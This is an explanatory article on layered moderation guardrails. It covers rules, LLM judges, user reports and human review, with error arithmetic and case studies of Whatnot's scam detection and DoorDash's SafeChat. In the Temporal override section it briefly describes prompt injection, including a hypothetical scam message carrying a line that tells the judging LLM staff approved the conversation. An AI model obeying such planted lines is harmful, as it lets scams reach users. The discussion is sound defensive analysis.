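# System-level safety guardrails: how language models, older rules, flags, user reports and human review work together

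## The layers of a safety system and how their errors combine

Online services that carry messages, posts, listings or requests use guardrails to decide which of them to let through. A guardrail is any check that can stop an action, change it or send it to somebody for review, before or after the action takes effect. Services usually combine several guardrails, each of which is called a layer. In recent years many services have added a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read a case and return a verdict, a score or an explanation. These services have mostly kept their older layers as well.

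Engineers often test the LLM by itself on labelled cases and report its accuracy. But how much harm reaches people also depends on what the other layers catch, which cases all the layers miss, and whether anyone acts on the verdicts.

### What each layer has to work with

In a hypothetical marketplace for used goods, buyers and sellers message each other, and scammers try to persuade buyers to pay outside the site.

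The oldest layer is the legacy rule, a fixed condition that predates the LLM. On the marketplace, such a rule might block any message that contains a bank account number. It checks only the characters of the message, takes a tiny fraction of a second, and acts before the buyer reads the message. A seller can get past it by writing "ask me for the digits later". A service with hundreds of these rules runs them in a rule engine, software that checks each condition and triggers an action when one is met.

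An operational flag is a marker that comes from running the service, such as a record that the seller opened the account this morning or that the site banned the same phone number in March. The flag usually exists before the message does, so looking it up takes almost no time and the service can use it before any harm occurs. But it contains no information about the message itself, and a flag for new accounts also marks honest sellers who have just joined.

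The LLM uses the meaning of the text and whatever else engineers include in its input, such as the written policy, the earlier conversation and the flags. It can classify "let's sort the money out between ourselves, the site takes a cut" as an invitation to pay elsewhere, even though none of those words is on any keyword list. It is slower than a rule and costs more to run. The LLM acts before the harm if the service holds the message until it has been classified, but may act too late if the service delivers the message first and checks it afterwards.

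A human reviewer can see the whole file, including the photographs, the seller's history and past complaints. Cases reach the reviewer by escalation, which means passing a case to a slower or more qualified judge, or to an outside authority. A case may take a minute to read but can wait far longer in the queue, and the buyer is safe during that wait only if the system is still holding the message.

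A user report is a complaint or notice from someone who encountered the content, the account or the harm. For example, the buyer who paid and received nothing presses the "report" button. The report comes too late to protect this buyer, but it may help protect the next one. It also adds information that no earlier layer had about what happened after the message arrived. On the forum site Reddit, user reports work alongside written rules, LLM judgement and volunteer moderators.

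Appeals correct cases where the system blocks something harmless. For example, a seller sends a parcel's tracking number, a rule blocks it as a bank account number, and the seller appeals. By then the block has done its damage, which may be small (a late parcel) or large (a closed shop).

### Where LLMs now work

Large platforms now use LLMs at several points in their safety systems. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys these uses and sorts them into four stages.

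Before a smaller classifier can detect abuse, it needs to be trained on thousands of examples labelled "abusive" or "harmless", which people produce slowly. LLMs now write synthetic examples of new kinds of abuse and label real ones in bulk, but the labels reflect the biases of the model that produced them. In work that the survey cites, models trained mainly to follow instructions labelled too little content as abusive, while models further tuned on human feedback labelled too much. A classifier trained on such labels learns the same bias, a problem Kath and colleagues call circular bias.

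Volume is the problem at the detection stage. An LLM generates its answer one token at a time, so running a large one on every post is often too slow and too expensive. Platforms therefore tend to reserve large LLMs for ambiguous cases, such as sarcasm, coded language or long-running harassment, and use small, fast models for most posts.

In review and appeals, LLMs summarise long threads and video transcripts for human moderators, draft the explanation sent to the user, and collect the user's account in an appeal. Kath and colleagues report that fluent wording misleads moderators into accepting wrong explanations. In the last stage, auditing, LLMs generate attacks on the system to find its weak points and search past decisions for bias against particular groups.

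The same model, or two closely related models, may label the training data, judge the post, brief the reviewer and audit the result. These four steps may therefore share the same errors, even though an organisation chart would show them as separate checks.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

The idea that safety depends on the whole system, not on any one part, is older than LLMs and comes from the study of industrial accidents. Its best-known form is the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), the model developed over about ten years, under the direct influence of John Wreathall. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains it to doctors. Hazardous technologies have many successive defences, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, surgeons, pilots and procedures. Each defence is like a slice of cheese, except that its holes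 keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips and violations by people who work directly with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and they can lie dormant for years. A banned-word list that nobody has revised since the slang changed is a latent condition. Reason argued that active failures are hard to foresee, but that an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before an accident if it has a culture in which people report mishaps and near misses. On that view, user reports and appeals settle individual cases and also show where the holes are.

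Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that accident models based on failing parts left out a whole class of accidents. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) retells an incident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents blew out through the relief valve into the air.

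Every component did what its specification required. More reliable components would not have helped, because the fault lay in how two sensible instructions interacted. Leveson concluded that safety is an emergent property, one that exists only at the level of the whole system. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. Leveson's account treats accidents as failures of control, in which the system either lacked a constraint that would have kept the interactions of its parts within safe limits or did not enforce one it had.

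A marketplace's moderation system might suspend automatic blocking whenever an incident ticket is open, so that a software fault cannot block thousands of honest sellers. If the LLM correctly scores a message as fraud during an incident, the message still goes out because blocking is suspended.

Leveson was also wary of the usual remedy of adding another layer, because redundancy adds complexity, which brings its own faults. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, all the software problems came from the system that managed the redundancy. People under pressure to save time and money also gradually weaken defences through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. Two decades later, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still treats component failure as one cause among several and asks engineers to design the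 controls at the start instead of certifying them at the end.

The argument reached AI policy in March 2024, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They criticized the effort to build models that refuse every dangerous request, using phishing as an example. A phishing email is an ordinary email about a deadline with a link in it. The harmful content is on the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They concluded that defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of bad web addresses, belong mainly outside the model, where attacks arrive. They added that reviewing an account's hundreds of past requests is far easier than judging one request as it comes in.

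Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions. They said that a model should refuse to make sexual imagery of children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that their argument holds less strongly for failures other than misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, took up those exceptions and argued that some interventions make sense at the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The point about context still applies to an LLM that judges messages. Such an LLM is one of the outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, but it has the same handicap as the email writer whenever it gets the message without the link, the ban history or the earlier complaints.

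Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's distinction to AI and objects that people in the field mistake the reliability of models for safety. The objection is fair to a point, but reliability figures are what services have, so the next step is to see how well they can support an estimate for the whole system.

### Four measures

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches. Precision is the share of caught cases that are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check catches. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. In medicine, recall is called sensitivity, the false positive rate is one minus specificity, and the base rate is called prevalence.

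Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern wrongful catches, but precision is a share of all the messages caught, while the false positive rate is a share of all the harmless messages. If nearly all messages are harmless, a check that wrongly catches only 1% of them can still catch more harmless messages than there are harmful ones in the whole system.

Many checks return a score, and the service acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

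### Two layers side by side

The numbers in this example are invented. A service carries 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are harmless. Its legacy rules have a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so on their own they flag 4,000 harmful messages and 990 harmless ones, a precision of about 80%. The LLM has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so on its own it flags 9,000 harmful messages and 9,900 harmless ones, a precision of just under 48%.

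Now let either layer block. A harmful message gets through only if both miss it. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that whether the rules miss a harmful message tells us nothing about whether the LLM misses it too. Then the miss rates multiply:

0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 600 of the 10,000 harmful messages.

Together, the two layers catch 94% of harmful messages (the combined recall). A harmless message gets through only if neither layer blocks it, which happens with probability 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98901. The other 1.099% of the 990,000 harmless messages, about 10,880, are wrongly blocked. Of the 20,280 messages blocked in total, 9,400 are harmful, so precision is about 46%.

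*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the general formulas for this "OR" arrangement. For two layers with recalls R₁ and R₂ and false positive rates F₁ and F₂, the combined recall is R₁ + (1 − R₁)R₂ and the combined false positive rate is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂). Adding a layer can therefore raise both recall and the false positive rate, but cannot lower either.

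Once the LLM is in place, the old rules catch 400 harmful messages that it misses, but they also wrongly block about 980 harmless ones that it would have passed. Only 29% of these additional messages are harmful, although the rules had a precision of 80% on their own. Testing the rules alone would not show this drop. Whether stopping 400 frauds justifies blocking 980 sellers depends on how serious each harm is, which these figures don't measure.

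The base rate affects precision more than most people expect. If both layers stay the same but only 0.1% of messages are harmful, the pair catches 940 harmful messages and about 10,980 harmless ones, and precision drops from 46% to 8%. At a base rate of 10%, precision would be about 90%. A service that tests its guardrail on a set where half the cases are harmful will therefore report a higher precision than it gets on live traffic.

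### When layers fail together

There is good reason to doubt the assumption that the LLM's errors are independent of the rules' errors. The messages that the rules miss are indirect, with no bank details or banned words, and they may well be harder for an LLM to detect too. If the LLM catches only 85% of the 6,000 messages that the rules miss, it catches 5,100 and lets 900 through, 50% more than if the errors were independent.

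The LLM's overall recall can stay the same. If it catches 3,900 of the 4,000 messages that the rules catch, its total can still be 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%, so testing the LLM alone would give the same result in both cases. But the rules now miss 900 of the 1,000 messages that the LLM misses, up from 600, so they add only 100 catches instead of 400. In the extreme case, the rules miss all 1,000 and add nothing. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical testing. Positive dependence between two tests makes the second more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative.

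Engineers call the extreme form common-cause failure, where two or more layers fail on the same case for the same reason. In the marketplace, a scammer might put the phone number inside a photograph. If the service passes only text to its checks, the rules and the LLM both miss it, and adding a second LLM that reads the same text would not help. In medicine, AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health-care research agency, describes holes in the layers that line up more often than they would if they were independent, and lists badly designed work schedules and poor teamwork among the reasons. If a schedule leaves a whole shift tired, several layers become weaker at once.

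Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions check each other. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that when Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight tested this, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes a newer experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with programs that twelve AI models had written for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

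LLMs used as judges also seem to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, and when each is accurate. The last finding suggests that replacing two mediocre judges with two good ones may lower each judge's miss rate but make their remaining misses more alike.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the closest measurement to the arithmetic above, though its cases are actions that an AI agent proposes to take on a computer, such as deleting a database, rather than messages between people. Yang collected 1,119 of these actions, 560 of them labeled "block", and tested a layer of 174 text-matching rules and four LLM judges on them. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, and one LLM missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4%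 would get past both, and the measured figure was 1.3%. For two LLMs that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would let 1.1% get past both, but the measured figure was 5.2%.

Yang turns such results into an effective number of layers. If P is the share of harmful cases that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, then

n = ln P / ln g.

Two layers with independent errors count as n = 2 layers. For the pair of LLMs, n was 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. For the rules with one LLM, n was 2.06. Across all pairs, n ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 for two LLMs and from 1.80 to 2.13 for rules with an LLM. Choosing the second LLM from another company helped little, and there was no advantage among judges whose exact version Yang recorded.

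This is the best argument in the evidence for keeping old rules after adding an LLM, but it needs several qualifications. Authors wrote the test cases, and no attacker adapted to the guardrails. An attacker who knows the rules can write something that none of them matches. On one of the three sets of cases, which covered cloud systems that the rules had not been written for, the rule layer missed 53% of what it should have blocked, and a layer that makes too many errors is no use even if those errors are independent. Independence was also not established, even for the rules. No coupling was detected, but the intervals were wide enough that some could exist.

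Yang also could not determine why the LLMs failed together. They might share a flaw, or some cases might be hard for anything that reads text. Case difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on how difficulty was measured. The cause matters because using a different judge can fix a shared flaw but can't do much about cases that are hard for every judge.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in the combined system. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But when the rule layer was combined with any three of the LLM judges, the system caught no more actions than before, because the judges were already catching everything the new rules caught.

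Human reviewers can also repeat the model's errors. Reviewers who read the post and its history before seeing the LLM's verdict can make different kinds of errors from the model. Starting from the LLM's fluent summary partly removes that advantage, if the finding about persuasive explanations in the survey by Kath and colleagues holds in daily work. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the protective layers around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance. There is even less evidence for systems that include human reviewers.

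### Cascades

In the arrangement so far, both layers could block messages, and the LLM had to process nearly all of them. Even if the rules run first and the LLM skips what they block, it still processes 995,010 of the million messages. A cascade takes less computation because each later layer receives only what an earlier layer sends on. Usually, a fast filter comes first, sends on anything suspicious and lets the rest through. The delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade for delivery messages, with a filter that takes little computation, an LLM and graded action.

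Here a harmful message is caught only if both layers catch it, so recalls multiply where miss rates did before. Give the filter a recall of 95% and the LLM a recall of 90%, with independent errors:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

Of 10,000 harmful messages, the filter misses 500, the LLM misses another 950, and the cascade catches 8,550. Its combined recall is 85.5%, lower than that of either layer, though each looks excellent on its own. A perfect LLM would raise it only to 95%, because the 500 messages the filter misses never reach the LLM. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about patients in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. When a first test with poor sensitivity gives a false negative, the patient never gets the second test, however good it is.

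In return, the cascade wrongly flags fewer harmless messages. If the filter wrongly sends 10% of harmless messages to the LLM, that is 99,000 messages, and the LLM wrongly flags 1% of them, or 990. Precision is then about 90%, compared with 46% when the two layers run side by side, and the LLM reads 108,500 messages instead of almost a million.

Dependence between the layers can also have the opposite effect. When both layers find the same harmful messages easy to detect, the second catches a larger share of what the first sends on, so combined recall rises, here to at most 90%. The risk then comes from harmless messages that look suspicious to both layers. Fanshawe and colleagues describe this reversal for medical tests. Whether to "diversify the layers" therefore depends on how the layers are connected.

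Cascades also distort measurements of their own accuracy. The LLM's recall may be 90% on the cases it receives while the whole service's recall is 85.5%, and the 500 messages that the filter wrongly let through are not recorded as errors. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates from such sequences are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for the cases that never reached the later test.

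### Reviewer hours

Suppose a person has to confirm every message the system catches, which takes one minute per message. The table shows the result for the hypothetical million messages.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages caught | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6,000 | 990 | 80% | 83 |
| LLM alone | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 315 |
| Either may block, independent errors | 600 | 10,880 | 46% | 338 |
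| Either may block, LLM catches 85% of what the rules miss | 900 | 10,880 | 46% | 333 |
| Cascade of filter and LLM | 1,450 | 990 | 90% | 159 |

If the million messages are one day's traffic, 338 hours of review would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts with no pause between cases, and they would spend 181 of those hours on harmless messages. At the lower base rate of 0.1%, review still takes 199 hours but finds only a tenth as many harmful messages. Each one found then takes nearly 13 minutes of review, up from about two.

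Few services can hire enough reviewers to clear the queue. Suppose this one has 20 reviewers, who can handle 9,600 cases a day, and it delivers any message not reviewed by evening. If the reviewers take cases in random order and never make mistakes, they stop about 4,450 harmful messages, or 45% of the total, even though the two automatic layers flagged 94%. Sorting the queue by the LLM's score would improve this result. Raising the threshold would also help, though it would lower recall. Holding every unreviewed message would bring the figure back to 94% but leave thousands of honest people waiting.

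An LLM's measured miss rate also depends on how the evaluation counts escalation. In Yang's study, one LLM answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if handing a case to a person counts as catching it, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The right figure depends on whether a reviewer is available to take the case, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

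The harmful messages that got through are even harder to count, because nothing flagged them. In the independent case, the service delivered 979,720 messages, 600 of them harmful. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of the delivered messages would spend 167 hours and should expect to find about six harmful ones. With the weaker LLM, where 900 get through, they should expect about nine. Counts this small vary by two or three in either direction by chance, so one reviewer could spend a month on the sample without learning which of the two systems the service is running.

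## Whatnot: adding an LLM to an existing rule engine

Whatnot is an online marketplace where sellers auction goods over live video. Collectors founded it in 2019 to trade items such as sports cards and comic books, and it now also covers fashion, electronics and many other categories. Buyers and sellers can message each other directly, and scammers use this feature to approach newcomers who don't yet know the rules.

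Whatnot already had a rule engine when it added an LLM. According to ZenML's *LLM-Enhanced Trust and Safety Platform for E-commerce Content Moderation*, a summary of the company's 2023 description of the system, the engine worked well for late shipments, refunds and cancellations, where a rule only has to compare numbers, but it could not follow a conversation. Separate machine-learning models checked messages one at a time. A scam on Whatnot typically opens with a harmless question about a product or news of a giveaway, moves to friendly chat, and only later tries to take the conversation off the site. Each message could look innocent by itself, so checking them individually gave low precision. Whatnot kept the engine and added the LLM's score as another number for its rules to compare.

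### One message through the system

A seller receives a message that appears to come from Whatnot. The sender claims a payment was declined and asks the seller to email some details to "activate instant payout". Whatnot's advice to users about scams includes an almost identical message.

The system first checks signals from the sender's account, such as its age and messaging pattern, to decide whether to run the LLM. An account that opened yesterday and has already written to forty strangers would probably trigger the LLM. But if a scammer has taken over an account with years of ordinary trading, the LLM might never receive the conversation.

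If the account qualifies, the system builds a prompt from the sender's user ID, the direct messages the sender wrote, the full exchange with the other user (with times and sender IDs) and a description of scams known on the site. When scammers began putting text inside images, Whatnot added software that extracts the text and includes it in the prompt. The LLM can then check text like the photographed phone number that got through in the hypothetical marketplace above.

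Whatnot prompts the LLM to assess whether the conversation indicates a scam attempt. The LLM returns a score from 0 to 1, called "scam_likelihood", and a written explanation. In a sample that ZenML describes, the explanation cites a request for card details, an urgent need for money and a story about a failed payment.

A rule then combines the score with facts about the account. The published example has four conditions: a score above 0.6, an account younger than a set number of days, a high rate of messages and few past orders. If all four hold, the system temporarily disables some of the account's features and alerts the operations team. A reviewer receives the score and the explanation, investigates, and makes the final decision about the account. Because the reviewer starts from the LLM's explanation, the review carries the risk that Kath and colleagues found in persuasive explanations.

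How much people decide today is less clear. In a transparency report required by EU law, Whatnot (2026) says it took 134,891 actions against EU accounts on its own initiative in 2025, including 111,457 bans. It describes this work as primarily automated. The count covers all of its automated detection, so the LLM may have been involved in only some of these cases.

Whatnot reversed 1.3% of those actions on appeal, up from 0.46% in the Whatnot (2025) report, which covers the year to mid-February 2025. The 1.3% doesn't measure the share of actions that were wrong, because most actions were never appealed. Users appealed fewer than 4% of all the company's actions in 2025, and Whatnot granted 42% of those appeals. Bots rarely appeal, but an unknown number of honest users also give up without appealing.

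### The 2023 figures

Whatnot reported in 2023 that it proactively detected over 95% of scam attempts within minutes, with 96% precision. ZenML notes that nobody outside the company checked these figures, and that Whatnot did not disclose the number of scam attempts or the false positive rate. ZenML's summary also gives no measurement method.

Reviewers can check precision from the flagged accounts alone, but recall, the share of all scam attempts that the system catches, also depends on the scams that nobody noticed. ZenML lists "high recall" as a separate result, without a number, so the 95% may be a different measure, such as the share of known scams that the system found before a user complained. If the system finds 950 scams and users report another 50, that share is 95%. If there were 500 more that the system missed and nobody reported, its recall would be only 63%.

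### Calibration and fallbacks

ZenML's *Building a Production LLM Platform for Live Shopping and Trust & Safety* describes a shared internal platform that Whatnot had built for its LLM work by April 2026. Whatnot uses the platform partly to check the quality of LLM output. The team that owns a task writes a standard for good answers, and a second LLM judges the first one's output against it. To calibrate the judge, the team has subject experts label real examples, then adjusts the judge until its scores match theirs. The team can then run the judge on live output and track how often it agrees with people, since falling agreement is an early sign that something has changed. The platform also searches for rare or strange cases for people to label, so that the test examples stay current as the site changes.

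This is a sensible way to maintain a judge, but Whatnot published no accuracy figures for it. ZenML also points out that the company did not discuss how often its experts agree. If two experts disagree about what counts as harassment, a judge calibrated to one will look wrong to the other. Calibration also can't reveal scams in conversations that the LLM never received.

The platform switches automatically to another LLM provider when one has trouble. This keeps the service running, but a score of 0.6 from the backup model may not mean the same as 0.6 from the usual one. If the backup gives typical scams a score of 0.5, the example rule will stop acting on them during the outage, without an error message. Each backup therefore needs its own calibration, and perhaps its own threshold. A backup model also adds little as a second opinion, since Yang found that choosing a judge from another company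 barely reduced shared errors.

### When the rule and the LLM disagree

In Whatnot's example, the LLM's output is one input to a rule. Even a score of 0.99 has no effect if the account is too old.

The other basic design starts with the LLM's verdict and lets hard rules override it. Temporal, a software company, publishes a recipe for this with working code, *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*. The LLM classifies a text as "safe", "review" or "block" and gives its reasoning. The code then searches the text for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. Any match changes the verdict to "block", and the record keeps the LLM's original verdict and reasoning for a later audit. The rules can only make the verdict stricter. Temporal justifies the override by citing two problems that affect LLMs but not a search for an email address: LLMs sometimes make things up, and attackers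 can manipulate them by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in the text it is judging.

Whatnot's example favours precision because the score and the account conditions must agree, whereas an override lets either layer block, which favours recall.

Suppose a buyer writes to a seller: "The courier wants an email for the pickup code, please use ana@example.com." The earlier messages are all about the parcel. The LLM gives a scam score of 0.05 or, in Temporal's version, the verdict "safe". The signal design delivers the message because 0.05 is below 0.6, but the override design blocks it because it contains an email address.

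The Whatnot Community Guidelines forbid sharing another user's email address without permission and taking payment outside the site. The buyer has done neither, so under those guidelines the override is a mistake. But a scammer could send a similar message with an added line telling the LLM that Whatnot staff have already approved the conversation. If that line leads the LLM to return 0.05 again, the signal design delivers the scammer's message, while the override design blocks it.

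The two designs also fail differently when a rule is out of date. Suppose scammers have moved from email to a chat app. In the override design, the email rule no longer catches them, but the LLM still can, because its verdict applies whenever no rule matches. However, the old rule keeps blocking messages from honest users like the buyer above. A better LLM can't prevent this, so someone has to read the overrides and change the rule.

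Temporal's record makes it fairly easy to check whether the hard rules' overrides were justified. In each override, a rule blocked something the LLM would not have blocked, so a reviewer can sample a hundred and count how many were justified. The record is less useful for studying how the layers overlap. The code skips the hard rules whenever the LLM has already chosen "block", so engineers can't see how often both would have caught the same message.

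In the signal design, an outdated condition can block action on a correct LLM score. Suppose the rule covers only accounts less than 30 days old, and scammers have started buying two-year-old accounts. The LLM scores a conversation at 0.97, but the age condition fails, so the rule doesn't fire. If account age also determines which conversations go to the LLM, there may be no score to find later. A condition that is too broad does less damage, because a low LLM score still protects honest senders.

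A service can combine the designs. It could reserve hard overrides for violations that don't depend on context, and send any case with a very high LLM score to a reviewer regardless of the account's age. Someone would still need to check old rules against recent cases.

### Fewer shill bids and fewer reports

In July 2026 Whatnot announced progress against a different kind of fraud, shill bidding, in which sellers or people connected to them bid on the seller's own goods to raise the price. *Explaining shill bidding* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example with three real bidders who value an item at 400, 350 and 300. Without a shill bid, the price would reach about 355. If the seller bids 390 under another name, the top bidder pays about 395 and may never learn that the seller raised the price.

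Whatnot said shill bidding fell by nearly 80% in six months and user reports of suspected shill bidding fell by 45%, according to Morton in *Whatnot Says Shill Bidding Activity Down Nearly 80% After Expanding Enforcement*. The company also said it was using five times as many signals to find suspicious activity. Morton points out that Whatnot gave no totals and did not say whether the 80% refers to bids, auctions, accounts or something else.

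The announcement is weak evidence about LLMs in particular, because Whatnot also credited additional investigators, data scientists and engineers, who work on links between accounts, devices, bidding patterns and suspicious cancellations. Whatnot's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Fraud* (2026) mentions both LLM-powered models and maps of connections between accounts, which can expose people working together. Those connections may be better evidence of shill bidding than any message.

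The two percentages can differ because they measure different things, and several explanations fit them equally well. One is that some reports are mistaken, since a buyer who keeps losing to the same rival may suspect a shill when the rival just wants the item. If 44 of every 100 reports were mistaken at the start, and that number stayed the same while the other 56 fell by 80%, there would now be about 55 reports, a drop of 45%.

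Every report may also have been correct, with users becoming more alert. In that case, 20% of the original shill bidding is producing 55% of the original reports, so each remaining case is 2.75 times as likely to be reported.

A less favorable explanation is that shill bidding actually fell by only 45%, in line with the reports, and sellers learned to avoid detection. If Whatnot's figure counts the cases it detects, a drop in recall from 80% to 29% would produce the same numbers. This is less likely because using more signals should raise recall, but Whatnot published nothing to rule it out.

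Other platforms show that reports can fall for reasons other than better behaviour. In October 2025, the social network Bluesky began placing toxic replies from strangers behind an extra click, and daily reports of anti-social behaviour dropped by about 79% (Bluesky, 2026). The replies were still there, but fewer people saw them, which benefits readers. Reports per 1,000 monthly users also fell by 50.9% over the year, but Bluesky attributes part of this to a backlog in early 2025, when several people could report the same post while it waited for review. Only about 3% of its users reported anything that year.

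A percentage fall also doesn't show how much harm remains. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) presents a fall of more than 50% in user reports of scam ads over 15 months as progress. According to a company document from December 2024, described in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, users saw an estimated 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, according to a 2023 document. People who get no useful response may stop reporting, so the number of reports can fall while the scams continue. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave a selective view of its work.

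Whatnot could also unintentionally discourage reports by not telling users what it did to the account they reported. Its *Reporting & Help* explains that users can check a report's status, but that Whatnot withholds the action it took, partly because details would help people evade enforcement. If users stop reporting, Whatnot loses both the complaints and the information it uses to improve its detection.

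If the number of auctions, the reporting button and users' willingness to complain stay the same, a fall in reports still probably means that fewer people are noticing something wrong. Reports don't capture shill bidding when buyers overpay without noticing it.

Whatnot could narrow down the explanations by publishing the share of reports that its investigators confirm. That share should have dropped from 56% to about 20% if mistaken reports explain the gap, or stayed near 100% if users became more alert. To find out whether sellers are evading detection, investigators would have to examine a random sample of auctions, including ones that no system flagged and no buyer reported.

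## DoorDash: a cheap filter, an LLM and graded action on delivery messages

DoorDash is a delivery company whose app connects customers, restaurants and couriers, called Dashers. Customers and Dashers can message and phone each other during a delivery, and a few use the chat to insult or threaten the other person. DoorDash (2024) described verbal abuse and harassment as the most common kind of safety incident on its platform.

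DoorDash checks every chat message before delivering it, with a system called SafeChat. A single message can frighten a Dasher who is on the way to the sender's door, whereas a scam on Whatnot takes a whole conversation to develop. The Dasher and the sender are in contact for 6 to 40 minutes, so a verdict that arrives an hour later can't help the Dasher. The fullest account of the system is *SafeChat*, a talk given at a conference in Boston in June 2026 by Bruna Pereira, a software engineer who leads a trust and safety team at DoorDash.

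### Why the LLM can't read everything

Each day, people on DoorDash exchange over 4 million chat messages (about 46 a second), make over 400,000 calls and send over 200,000 images. When the project began, people on the business side suggested having an LLM check each message and delivering only those it classified as safe. But an LLM call took 2 to 10 seconds on average, and delaying a chat message by more than a fraction of a second disrupts the conversation. DoorDash would also have had to pay for over 4 million LLM calls a day.

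The team first collected data for about a month and a half by running a free moderation service on the chat without acting on the results. It found that only a "small single-digit percent" of messages were unsafe, so a fast filter could clear most of the traffic and leave the hard cases to the LLM.

A DoorDash engineering post also called *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes a first version with three layers. The first layer, the free service, cleared about 90% of messages. A fast, inexpensive LLM checked the rest and left 0.2% for a slower, more precise LLM. After several months, the team had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers.

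### One message through the chain

Suppose a customer sends a Dasher an insult. SafeChat first filters out messages that need no judgement, such as empty ones and common pleasantries, and sends images to a separate process. The insult then goes to the classifier, which runs on DoorDash's own servers and costs nothing per message.

The classifier returns a safe score and an unsafe score that add up to 1. If the unsafe score is 0.5 or lower, DoorDash censors any swear words and delivers the message. If it is higher, the message goes to the LLM. Pereira compared the classifier to an airport metal detector, which picks out people for a closer look without establishing that they are dangerous. The team wanted the classifier to answer within 100 milliseconds for 90% of messages. Messages sent to the LLM can take up to three seconds, according to the 2025 post, but most senders never experience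 that delay.

The LLM scores the message on several scales, including how profane, how threatening and how sexual it is. DoorDash then chooses among four grades of action.

| Severity | Example in the talk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Swearing | Censor the word and deliver the message |
| Medium | An insult | Block the message |
| High | A threat | Block the message and let the affected person cancel the order at no cost |
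| Very high | None | Block the message, cancel the order, warn the sender and end the affected person's involvement |

DoorDash has given different figures for the share of messages sent to the LLM. In the talk, Pereira said it was less than 10%, which could be up to 400,000 messages a day. According to the 2025 post, the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 a day for the LLM at the same volume.

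The difference affects how much abuse the LLM can catch. If 1% of messages are unsafe and only 0.2% of messages reach the LLM, at least four-fifths of the unsafe ones never reach it. This may overstate the problem, because the single-digit estimate came from a free moderation service, and the one in the first version of SafeChat had low precision. Many of the messages counted as unsafe may have been harmless. DoorDash has not published a rate of unsafe messages based on human labels, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimate is too high.

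### What a score allows

Suppose one customer writes "where's my damn food" and another writes "I know your car and I'll be waiting for you". An LLM that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" might reasonably call both unsafe. DoorDash would then have to treat them alike, either letting a Dasher cancel an order over the word "damn" or merely censoring a threat. With separate scores, the first message might get 2 out of 5 for profanity and 0 for threat, and the second 0 for profanity and 5 for threat. DoorDash could then censor the first message and let the Dasher cancel the order over the second.

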